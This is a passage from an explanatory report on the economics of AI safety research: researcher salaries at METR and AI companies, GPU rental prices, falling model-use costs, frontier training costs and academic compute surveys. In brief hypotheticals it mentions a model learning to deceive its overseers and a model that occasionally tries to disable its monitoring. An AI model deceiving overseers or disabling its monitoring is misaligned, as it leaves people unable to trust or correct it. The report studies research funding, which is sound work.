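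Later accounts described the $100 million figure in two other ways. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Andrew Bosworth, a Meta executive, told employees it was the total compensation in some offers. A WIRED story, quoted by Siegler in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, said it was the first year's pay in larger packages, which were worth up to $300 million over four years, and that at least ten such offers went to OpenAI staff. What a competing employer would have to match depends heavily on whether the $100 million was a lump sum on joining, the whole package or one year of it.

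Everyone involved had a reason to misstate the size of Meta's offers. Altman was losing staff to Meta, and a high figure could make his rival look desperate. Meta's managers had a reason to give a low figure because they were talking to existing employees, who might well ask for the same pay. Reporters depended on whoever was willing to talk, and had little reason to cover an offer of $400,000.

Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer* reports that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, took a four-year package worth $250 million after Meta doubled its first offer. That averages $62.5 million a year, more than seven times METR's total spending in 2024. The same page reports that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down $1.5 billion, a figure Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". Even when a reported figure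 is accurate, the researcher may not receive all of it, because companies normally hand over shares in installments and a person who leaves early forfeits the rest. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, a year after accepting a package reportedly worth over $1 billion.

Some spending on researchers never appears as pay. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to bring over its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his team. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), an article in *Nature*, describes technology companies spending billions on such "reverse-acquihires", in which a company hires a start-up's best people without buying the start-up.

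Offers like $60 million a year from Meta matter less to a safety nonprofit than ordinary company offers, because hardly any of its candidates could get one. Many could get $1 million a year from some company.

### METR's adverts since 2023

METR has published pay ranges since around late 2023, so its job adverts are a rare record of how pay has changed at one safety nonprofit. Some of the dates below are approximate.

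| Date | Role | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Machine learning research engineer or scientist | $158,000–$276,000 |
| Early 2024 | Manager for tests of dangerous abilities | $209,000–$555,000 |
| May 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| Late 2024 | Technical recruiter | $150,000–$200,000 |
| December 2025 | Research stream lead | $250,000–$450,000 |
| March 2026 | Researcher, including stream leads | $250,000–$450,000 |
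| June 2026 | Researcher, including stream leads | $285,548–$503,116 |
| August 2026 | Evaluation execution | $286,000–$503,000 |

The bottom of METR's pay range for researchers rose 58 percent and the top 63 percent between its two general adverts, *ML Research Engineer/Scientist* from late 2023 and *Member of Technical Staff, Research* from March 2026. In the March advert, METR specifies that the range is base salary and that it might pay "much higher" for exceptional people. Three months later the bottom had risen another 14 percent and the top another 12 percent, according to a job board's copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). That brings the rise since late 2023 to a little over 80 percent at both ends.

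Measured from May 2024, when METR was offering research engineers up to $420,000, the top of the range had risen only 20 percent by June 2026. The earlier jump from $276,000 to $420,000, within about half a year, probably reflects a change in the job as well as in the market, because in May METR also sought skill at hiring and managing a small team. The early advert for a manager offered up to $555,000, more than the top of any range METR listed in 2026. The March 2026 advert merged several roles, including research stream lead, which METR had advertised at the same range in December.

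The bottom of the range is a steadier guide because it depends less on how senior a person METR would consider. It went from $158,000 to $180,000, then $250,000, then $286,000. Even this may overstate how much pay has risen for a given researcher, since METR may have started looking for more experienced people. The increase extends beyond research posts in the narrow sense. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, who runs the tests and builds the software behind them, has the same range as the research role. Support staff cost less. METR offered $150,000 to $200,000 for a *Technical Recruiter* in late 2024, when a research engineer could get twice as much.

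If all of METR's pay rose 81 percent, like the bottom of its range, salaries were half of its spending at the start, and no other prices changed, a fixed-basket index would stand at about 1.4. A dollar given to METR would then buy 71 percent of the staff and supplies it bought in late 2023. The true loss is probably smaller, for the reasons above, but unlikely to be trivial.

METR says it doesn't simply hire cheaper people because AI companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained them. It therefore wants staff who know current practice at those companies and could work there instead. METR said the central constraint on its output was growing its team with excellent researchers and engineers. In the same appeal, Barnes said that fundraising partly limits recruiting.

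Any appeal for donations will present money as useful, but METR's job adverts give this one some support. METR raised its advertised pay range twice in two and a half years, including by more than a tenth between March and June, and it would have had little reason to do that if it already had all the good applicants it wanted. The adverts don't show whether the higher pay brought in more researchers or whether METR raised it mainly to keep the ones it had. Since the appeal, METR has also banned gifts from employees of AI companies, the people whose wealth the boom has increased most.

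### Salary without shares

METR's *Careers* now describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Its range of $286,000 to $503,000 covers Anthropic's reported salaries, and the top of the range is higher than the most Meta paid research engineers in 2025.

So nearly all of the remaining gap is stock. The midpoint of METR's salary range is about $394,000. With an allowance for benefits and payroll taxes, a researcher on that salary costs METR roughly a third of what Anthropic spends on an average employee. Someone willing to give up a third of their pay to work on safety at a nonprofit would therefore still choose Anthropic, because moving to METR would mean giving up about two thirds.

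Resolution, an alignment research organization with a large new grant from Coefficient Giving, pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but has announced that it won't match the equity at frontier companies. This is because replacing Anthropic's average stock award with cash for 20 researchers would cost about $17 million a year, twice what METR spent in 2024. A company can grant shares without spending cash, and the shares gain value if the company does well, but a charity would have to raise the whole amount from donors every year.

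Stock is worth less to an employee than the same amount of cash, though, because its price can fall and shares in a private company are hard to sell. A candidate who doubts that an AI company will keep its value, or who wants to buy a house this year, may discount the offer heavily. Nonprofits can benefit most from this when recruiting early-career candidates with little savings, for whom a $300,000 salary is already far more than they need.

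### What tax returns add

Tax returns show what an employer actually paid, rather than the range it advertised. A charity's Form 990 names its officers and the five best-paid other employees who earned over $100,000. For those above $150,000, it also separates base pay from bonuses and benefits. Pay for employees who aren't named appears only as part of a total. The figures for Redwood's and METR's spending on pay in 2024 are such totals.

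Dividing total pay by the number of staff gives a poor estimate of what a researcher costs, especially at a fast-growing organization. Someone who joined in October adds only three months' pay to the total but counts as a whole employee. Pay reported for named individuals can also cover only part of a year. Ian Goodfellow's 2016 pay from OpenAI, for example, covered about ten months.

The returns also appear late. A charity whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, and can extend the deadline to November. Donors may therefore have had to wait until November 2026 to see what nonprofits paid in 2025, when Meta made its offers. The pay that METR advertised in June 2026 may not appear in a return until late 2027.

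Older tax returns are still useful for judging how much a charity can pay. OpenAI, then a charity, paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, nearly four times the top of METR's salary range ten years later. American law lets charities pay what similar employers, including companies, pay for similar work. METR's salaries are lower than total compensation at companies because of its budget, and perhaps because its donors wouldn't tolerate higher pay.

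### Pay for governance work

For many people who work on AI governance, the alternative is a government job. Pay on the General Schedule, the main American federal pay scale, was capped at $195,200 in 2025, regardless of experience or location. Britain's AI Security Institute pays technical staff an allowance on top of civil service salaries, and its 2025 job adverts put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000.

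A think tank can set its own salaries, so it can outbid a government while paying far less than METR. An offer of $200,000 is more than any salary on the federal scale but $86,000 less than METR's lowest researcher salary. Universities, the other main source of governance researchers, are even easier to outbid for postdocs. This supports the view that the boom has raised the cost of governance research less than it has raised the cost of alignment research.

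The exception is people an AI company would hire for its own policy team. Fore found that OpenAI's openings in February 2026 included product policy jobs as well as research, and that many of the company's salaries started above $200,000 before equity. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock covers all employees, including policy staff, though they probably get less than researchers do. Someone who received a third of the average would still get $500,000 a year in stock, on top of a salary that already exceeds the federal maximum. Lawyers and former officials who understand AI well are the most likely to get such offers, and they are also the hardest for a think tank to replace.

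### Whether researchers follow the money

Universities were losing AI researchers to companies before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70 percent of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a study of publication records in which a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to companies. The broadest evidence comes from Jurowetzki and colleagues, who followed 143,000 researchers through 1.7 million papers. According to a summary in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), they found that moves from universities to industry were rising. Their data end in 2021, so the boom cannot have started the trend, although it may have sped it up.

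The researchers most in demand elsewhere are the most likely to leave. Sanders and Schneier describe a 2025 paper that modeled researchers' moves to industry using data from nearly seven million papers. In its model, researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations.

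That ratio compares two extremes that differ in both age and citations, and it doesn't measure how many people leave. If an average veteran had a 0.02 percent chance of moving in a given year, a young star's chance would be 2 percent. If the veteran's chance were 0.2 percent, the star's would be 20 percent, and a university would lose most of its best young researchers within a few years. The pattern is discouraging for safety nonprofits in either case, because a researcher with five years' experience and several influential papers is close to their ideal candidate.

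It's harder to tell how much of this movement is due to pay. Publication records show where people work but not what they earn or what else they were offered. Companies also have far more computing power, which *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives as one simple reason for the migration. A company job can also appeal to a postdoc on a short contract, even at modest pay. The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower salaries for more scientific freedom. If AI researchers feel the same way but need a large computing cluster to use that freedom, some of them would leave a university for a company that paid no better.

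The data may also undercount the moves, because a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from the record, and companies have grown more secretive. This complicates another of Jurowetzki and colleagues' results, that researchers produce less cited, less disruptive and less novel work the longer they stay in industry. Their work may become more routine, or their employers may not publish their best work. Either way, safety researchers outside those companies have less good published work to build on. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* also finds signs that industry's dominance is already affecting which safety questions researchers study, and argues that universities should take on questions that are too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders.

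Some people move in the other direction. Barnes worked on alignment at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving led a safety team at Google DeepMind before he joined Britain's AI Security Institute, and few civil service salaries come close to what DeepMind pays. He later left his post as the institute's chief scientist for Resolution, but that move is weaker evidence of indifference to money because Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms.

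A few well-known cases don't show how common such moves are, and the people who make them may not be typical. Someone who has spent years at an AI company may own enough shares to live on a much lower salary. If so, high company pay draws researchers away from nonprofits now but makes it easier for some of them to return later. Anthropic's share offering will test this, because it lets thousands of employees sell their stock and removes one of their main reasons to stay.

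## Market prices for GPUs and AI model use

Computing is the other large expense of an experimental alignment lab. Renting a given chip for an hour cost more in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, but getting a fixed level of performance from a model costs a small fraction of what it did. Research on the most capable models has benefited much less from that price drop, because a lab studying the newest model's behavior can't test a cheap older one instead.

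### Renting a chip by the hour

Nvidia's H100 chip came out in 2022, and people still use it to run models and to train small and medium-sized ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental fell to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against actual deals, some of which it helped to arrange. The table shows the firm's price ranges since the 2023 shortage, from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and the yearly cost of 64 chips at the middle of each range.

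| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | 64 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $1.71 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $1.32 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $1.12 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $953,000 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $1.32 million |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $1.35 million |

Running 64 GPUs all year uses 560,640 GPU-hours, so the rise from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour added about $364,000 to the annual bill, enough to pay a researcher at METR. Still, the March 2026 price was no higher than in spring 2024 and nearly a quarter lower than in early 2023.

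H100 prices stopped falling, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep dropping as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do the same work at lower cost, became available. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons. Companies needed chips to run open-weight models, which had become popular. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, used far more tokens than earlier products. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised prices by more than the memory cost them, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped plans for new servers. AI companies also renewed their existing H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market.

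For a small buyer, finding chips was as hard as paying for them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Chips for rent without a contract had sold out everywhere, so labs without a contract were limited by supply rather than money. Some large providers also no longer rented out single servers. Contracts typically require a 25 percent prepayment, or about $330,000 for 64 chips at the March price, which is awkward for a nonprofit whose donors pay in installments.

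Prices since then have been erratic. The Korean news story *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on September 7 on Ornn, a trading platform for computing, up 22 percent from a month earlier. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 on October 16, up 4.6 percent in 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index was therefore at about $2.62 in mid-September, nine days after Ornn's $3.28. Either the price fell very fast in those nine days or the two measures cover different rentals. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53 in mid-October.

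At $2.74 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost $1.54 million for a year, although the index doesn't measure one-year contracts and is only roughly comparable with the table. The price may have dropped since. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips, so a lab that signed a one-year contract in September may have locked in a higher price.

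A lab with a one-year contract also pays for chips when they sit idle, as they often do in research while the team interprets its last experiment. At $2.35 an hour, a lab that uses its chips 40 percent of the time pays $5.88 for each hour of actual use. Renting chips only for the hours it needs, at the advertised $3.53, would cost less, provided chips are available at the time. The contract is cheaper only if the lab uses its chips at least two thirds of the time.

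### The cost of a fixed level of ability

The price of a GPU-hour doesn't reflect how much a model can do in that hour. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter on average. At that rate, it falls to about 8 percent of its original level in a year, a 13-fold drop. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that this is six times as fast as the fall in the cost of computing itself.

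Their main example is the price of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. That is more than 80-fold a year, far faster than the average.

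Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found token prices falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold on two mathematics benchmarks. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, estimates a fall of about 30-fold over the previous year. All of these falls are steep, but a lab can't budget around the average. A job that costs $100,000 today would cost about $31,000 next year at the slowest of these rates and $100 at the fastest.

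Falling model prices help a safety lab when an older model's abilities are good enough for the job. For example, a lab might need a model to read a million records of another model's behavior and flag the suspicious ones. If each reading is about as hard as a GPQA question, the cost has fallen from $300,000 to $400, and the lab no longer needs a grant to do the work. But it would have to check that the cheaper model is good at this particular job, since a model that matches o3 on science questions may be worse at noticing deception.

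### Testing the newest models

A lab that tests new models for dangerous abilities benefits little from the falling price of old ones. The evaluation described earlier uses five billion tokens, a million for each attempt at a task. SemiAnalysis, a heavy user of Anthropic's coding agent, was paying about $5 per million tokens in spring 2026. At that price, the evaluation would cost about $25,000 for each new model.

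The cost of an evaluation can rise even as tokens get cheaper, because more capable models can work on longer tasks, and testers want to know how the models behave on them. If the next model needs ten million tokens per attempt and the price of a token halves, the same evaluation costs $125,000. The lab could spend less by testing only short tasks, but it would learn nothing about the model's new abilities.

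*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the prices customers pay for tokens plunged. Token prices fell partly because of cheap open models and partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. On the same compute budget, an alignment lab that queries models through an API can therefore run many more experiments than before, while one that studies models' internal activity has to rent chips and can afford fewer hours on them.

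Redwood spent $473,000 on cloud computing and $150,000 on OpenAI's models in 2024. If chip rents rise 38 percent, as they did between October 2025 and March 2026, and the cost of using models falls 13-fold, the same usage would cost about $664,000 instead of $623,000, because the extra rent exceeds the saving on models. This assumes that Redwood would use models no better than those it used in 2024, which is unlikely for an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI.

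Phillips also argues that AI companies charge less for tokens than it costs to provide them, and that the gap is growing. If so, the companies' investors are paying part of every nonprofit's token bill. A nonprofit that plans three years of research around today's prices is relying on investors to keep covering the gap, or on costs falling enough to close it.

### What it costs to train a frontier model

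The leading companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so outsiders must estimate it. SemiAnalysis describes AI companies renting clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more, and a 100-megawatt cluster holds about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The firm's index price for the B200, a related chip, is $3.68 an hour. At that price, renting 48,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $380 million. This is only a rough guide to the cost of one run, because companies get better prices on large contracts but may use bigger clusters, and they also pay for failed attempts and earlier, smaller experiments.

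Company-wide spending is better documented. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes serving customers as well as research and training. The 2026 figure is almost six times what Anthropic spent on employees that quarter, whereas Redwood spent less on computing than on staff. Resolution's entire $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving would cover about a day and a half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at that quarter's rate.

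No safety nonprofit buys a training run on this scale, and a few hundred million dollars might not be enough for one. Cloud companies rent out clusters this large on four- or five-year contracts because they can borrow against the promised payments. Renting 48,000 chips for five years at $3.68 an hour each costs nearly $8 billion. A nonprofit would also need engineers who have done such a run before, and they are among the most expensive people in the industry. The result would be another frontier model, which many of the nonprofit's donors would regard as adding to the danger. Resolution has ruled out large training runs, although it has more money than most alignment nonprofits.

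This cost mainly keeps outside researchers from studying how training produces good or bad behavior in the most capable models. Suppose they suspect that a model learned to deceive its overseers from stories about deceptive AI in its training text. The direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one without those stories. At the frontier, that means paying for two training runs. The same problem affects research on whether leaving out dangerous biology makes a model safer, or when in training a bad habit first appears. A company can answer some of these questions cheaply because it already saves copies of its models during training, but outsiders can't unless the company shares those copies.

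Nonprofits can run the same comparisons on small models or train an open-weight model further. The second option gets closer to the frontier than it used to. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. But further training can't remove the effects of all the text a model was already trained on, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

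### What individual projects cost

Actual projects are much smaller. The $600,000 that Epoch AI received for computing in July 2026 would rent 25 H100s for a year at October's transaction price, pay for 24 evaluations like the one above at $5 per million tokens, or pay one or two researchers for a year at METR's rates. Epoch received $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, and $2.7 million a year later for a public tracker of data centers.

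A single project can also use a lot of computing quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* how its model, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. Alignment theorists hope to use models for similar work, in which a model searches at length for an argument that experts can then check, though Anthropic isn't a nonprofit and this project wasn't alignment research.

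The same $100,000 is two thirds of what Redwood spent on OpenAI's models in all of 2024. That spending supported a year of published experiments by a whole team. The 2024 models could not have done the later work at any price, so the comparison doesn't show that Redwood was frugal or Anthropic wasteful. Once a model can do something new and valuable, a lab that had no reason to spend $100,000 on tokens may suddenly have one.

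### Tokens in place of researchers' time

Theory groups used to need very little computing, but Resolution plans to buy tokens for what it calls semiautomated theory, in which models do part of the reasoning, and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments. It argues that frontier models can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theory is a good place to start because the work can be checked in more ways. For example, a proof can be checked for validity, while an experimental score can improve for reasons unrelated to safety. Of Resolution's grant, $52 million depends partly on its compute needs and partly on its success in hiring.

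Whether a lab should give a task to a model depends partly on cost. A researcher in the middle of METR's pay range costs around $480,000 a year, including an allowance for benefits and taxes, or about $10,000 per working week. At $5 per million tokens, that buys two billion tokens. If a model can do a week's work with fewer tokens than that, including failed attempts, it is cheaper than the researcher before adding the cost of checking the result. Checking can be most of the work if the model is good at writing arguments that look right. As tokens get cheaper or researchers more expensive, more tasks become cheaper to give to a model.

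A lab's compute bill can rise while the price of computing falls, because lower prices lead the lab to use more. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed a similar effect in the nineteenth century, when more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal. Whether total spending rises depends on how strongly use responds to price. If a 1 percent fall in price raises use by ε percent, spending is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − ε. After a 13-fold fall in price, a lab spends 67 percent more than before if ε is 1.2, and 40 percent less if ε is 0.8.

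CatalystNeuro expects spending to rise as AI gets cheaper, but businesses' behavior in 2026 only partly supports this. Phillips reports that businesses' use of AI surged while growth in their spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which has data on companies' payments, told him that the slowdown was greatest among the heaviest users, because a fairly cheap model now does much of what they need.

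AI researchers may be different, since their problems are hard enough to need the best models. Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. That growth can't last long, since a year of it would be a 4,096-fold increase, and OpenAI's researchers don't pay those prices. A nonprofit does, unless a company donates the credits, so its researchers will probably stop increasing their use well before OpenAI's do. Even so, cheaper tokens probably won't shrink an alignment lab's budget.

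Buying tokens replaces only some of a researcher's work. If a model instantly does the tasks that fill half of a researcher's time, the researcher can at most double their output, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. Those include choosing the problem and deciding whether to believe the answer. As models get better at the other tasks, a lab gains more from hiring people who are good at these two, and AI companies pay the most for such people. Cheap AI labor could reduce the number of researchers a nonprofit needs and still make each one harder to hire.

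### Whether the spending is worth it

Some supporters of AI safety work worry that compute budgets have grown faster than what researchers learn from them. A $10,000 experiment costs more than many committed donors give in a year, and the same money might save a life through a good health charity. Nonprofits usually think hard before creating a job, but a researcher may be able to start an expensive experiment without explaining to anyone how the result could reduce the risk from AI.

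The usual reply is that people cost more than computing. In Redwood's 2024 budget, staff cost about a third more than computing and models together. Three months of a METR researcher's time costs over $70,000 in salary alone, so another $10,000 for computing will rarely make a worthwhile project too expensive. A donor worried about waste should therefore first check whether the researchers are working on the right problem.

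The reply is weaker for projects that rely heavily on AI labor. Anthropic's cryptography project used about $1,700 of computing per hour. At that rate, a lab would spend the equivalent of the highest salary in METR's range in under two weeks. An experiment on that scale deserves as much scrutiny as a new job. It is also easier to scrutinize, because the lab can run a small part first and stop if the results look uninformative.

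Labs can also often save money by running fewer attempts per task, with little loss of precision. In the $25,000 evaluation, the lab tries each of the 500 tasks ten times. Suppose the model succeeds half the time overall, and differences between tasks account for 60 percent of the variation in results. Cutting to three attempts per task would lower the cost to $7,500 and raise the standard error of the success rate only from about 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Ten attempts would be worth paying for if the lab were looking for rare behavior, such as a model that tries to disable its monitoring once in a thousand attempts, because three attempts per task would often miss it.

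Another objection is that donated computing adds little because AI companies already run many of these experiments with far larger budgets. This is persuasive for work that helps a company sell its products, such as making models follow instructions more reliably. It is much less persuasive for an experiment that might show a company's own model to be unsafe, since the company has less reason to run it and may not publish the result. More skeptical critics doubt that we can learn much about far more capable models from experiments on today's. If they are right, cheaper computing would not help, and the salaries of the people running those experiments are wasted too.

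## Surveys and publication data on the academic compute gap

University AI researchers rarely rent chips. Most use machines that their lab or university already owns, so market prices are a poor guide to how much computing they have. Surveys and the hardware listed in papers are better evidence, and both suggest that a typical academic works with about four GPUs, while AI companies rent tens of thousands. How much this gap holds back research, and safety research in particular, is harder to establish.

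### Universities in 2025 and 2026

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) uses other people's data to argue that research money increasingly goes to the institutions that already have the most. Among 57 American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. The National Science Foundation kept its total funding steady in fiscal year 2025 but made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. A safety researcher at a rich department may therefore have far more compute than the averages below suggest.

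Universities now build hardly any notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 from 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. But academics can do useful research on models they didn't build, so the hardware they have for that research matters more than how many models they produce.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from the three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to find the type and number of GPUs in each paper, after testing the method on 400 hand-labeled papers. They multiplied the number of chips by each chip's top speed to estimate the computing power per paper. The median rose nearly 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to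 four A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Most of the growth came from faster chips and from teams moving from one or two chips to between three and eight. Only 12 percent of the 2025 papers that gave a number used nine or more. Papers with company authors tended to report more hardware, so the median for academics alone is probably lower.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models, accepted by eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and also found a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of GPUs.

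Published figures on GPU use are incomplete and often too low. Only 39 percent of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection gave both the type and number of GPUs, and only about 17 percent of those in Hao and colleagues' gave a number. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 lead authors, recruited through university email lists and social media with a $20 gift card. They could compare the survey answer with the published number for 140 papers. Authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 percent of these cases and fewer in 15 percent. Some explained that the published number excluded experiments that didn't make it into the paper.

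### Earlier surveys of GPU access

Allen and Taufer's figure for academic computing is also four GPUs, but it comes from a small survey that was two and a half years old when they used it. The survey, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), covered 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days. Some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days, and 10 percent had access to H100s, then the newest type.

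About 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. One reason is that buying chips was much cheaper than renting them for anyone who would use them heavily. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But colleagues have to share the machine, and some respondents waited two or three days for their turn, and longer before conference deadlines. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), the campus-wide clusters at leading American universities serve researchers from many disciplines, so AI researchers also compete with other scientists for time on them.

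Two thirds of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing three out of five or lower. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on that figure. This sample wasn't random, since the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and people annoyed about their computing have more reason to answer it.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 natural language processing researchers, recruited through their professional association's mailing list and Twitter. Of the 229 who stated how many GPUs they could use, 87.8 percent had access to only 9.7 percent of the total, or about five GPUs each, while fifteen people had access to 86 percent. The exact share depends heavily on those few people. The largest answer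 was 3,000 GPUs, out of about 11,200 in all, and without it the 9.7 percent would have been about 13 percent.

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in GPU access between universities and companies, because most company researchers also had few GPUs. Overall, 57 percent of respondents had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year for lack of computing. Researchers at small companies had the least trouble, although they were among those with the fewest GPUs. They may have chosen problems that suited their hardware.

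### Compute or talent

In mid-2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) surveyed American AI researchers about talent and data as well as computing, because a survey about computing alone can't establish whether it is the main constraint. CSET first published the results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. The team gathered email addresses for 3,900 company researchers and about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If the team wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than 2 percent answered.

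Respondents considered talent more important than computing. Ninety percent rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of computing and 51 percent for unique data. These ratings reflect average value, though. Nearly every project needs skilled people, but adding another wouldn't necessarily have improved it.

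CSET also asked what respondents would buy first if their project's budget doubled, which comes closer to measuring marginal value. Fifty-two percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth would buy computing. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing. Even so, 76 percent had at least sometimes changed a project because they had too little computing.

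These answers may understate the value of computing, because researchers adapt to what they have. Gil and Jha (2024) report in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* that academics steer their research toward what their machines can handle. One of CSET's respondents described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher rarely has to abandon a project for lack of computing, but might have done quite different research with more. Many academics also use university machines they don't pay for, so they have less reason to put computing first when they imagine spending a grant.

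Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between the GPU-hours that academics and company researchers had used on their most compute-intensive projects. But GPU-hours don't account for differences in chip speed. An A100 is more than four times as fast as the RTX 3090, a desktop chip popular with academics. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined papers from a leading conference in 2021 and found that teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Academics could therefore have used as many GPU-hours as company researchers and still done much less computing.

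The survey also predates ChatGPT. The respondents who used the most computing were the most worried about getting enough of it, and many more academics now work on models that need a lot of it. Hao and colleagues found that papers on large general-purpose models grew from 2 percent of accepted papers in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. A new survey might well find more concern about computing. But pay has also risen a lot since 2022, so talent could be harder to afford too, and respondents might still rank the two concerns in the same order.

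CSET concluded that giving everyone more computing could widen the existing inequality, because heavy users would be the most eager to take it. That isn't necessarily a problem for a donor who cares more about safety than equality. If a few safety groups can use far more computing than others, those groups should get it.

### Fewer academic-only teams

Besiroglu and colleagues used publication data to study how the compute gap affects what academics work on. They examined about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. For each subfield, they compared how often abstracts used words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "distributed computing", with the share of papers whose authors all worked at universities. A 10 percent increase in the frequency of these words was associated with a 1.73 percent decrease in the academic-only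 share. In language modeling, the decrease was 2.76 percent.

Their data on models show a larger change. Among notable models in the top quarter for computing use at the time, academic labs produced about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s.

The publication data fit the idea that expensive computing drives academics out of a subject, but they also fit other explanations. Companies invest in subjects with commercial value, such as translation, and would publish more papers on them even if computing were free. The academic-only share also falls when academics stay in a subject but team up with a company to use its chips, or take a company job for the pay. The word list is a rough measure because it includes ordinary words like "scale", "memory" and "days", although Besiroglu and colleagues got similar results with other lists.

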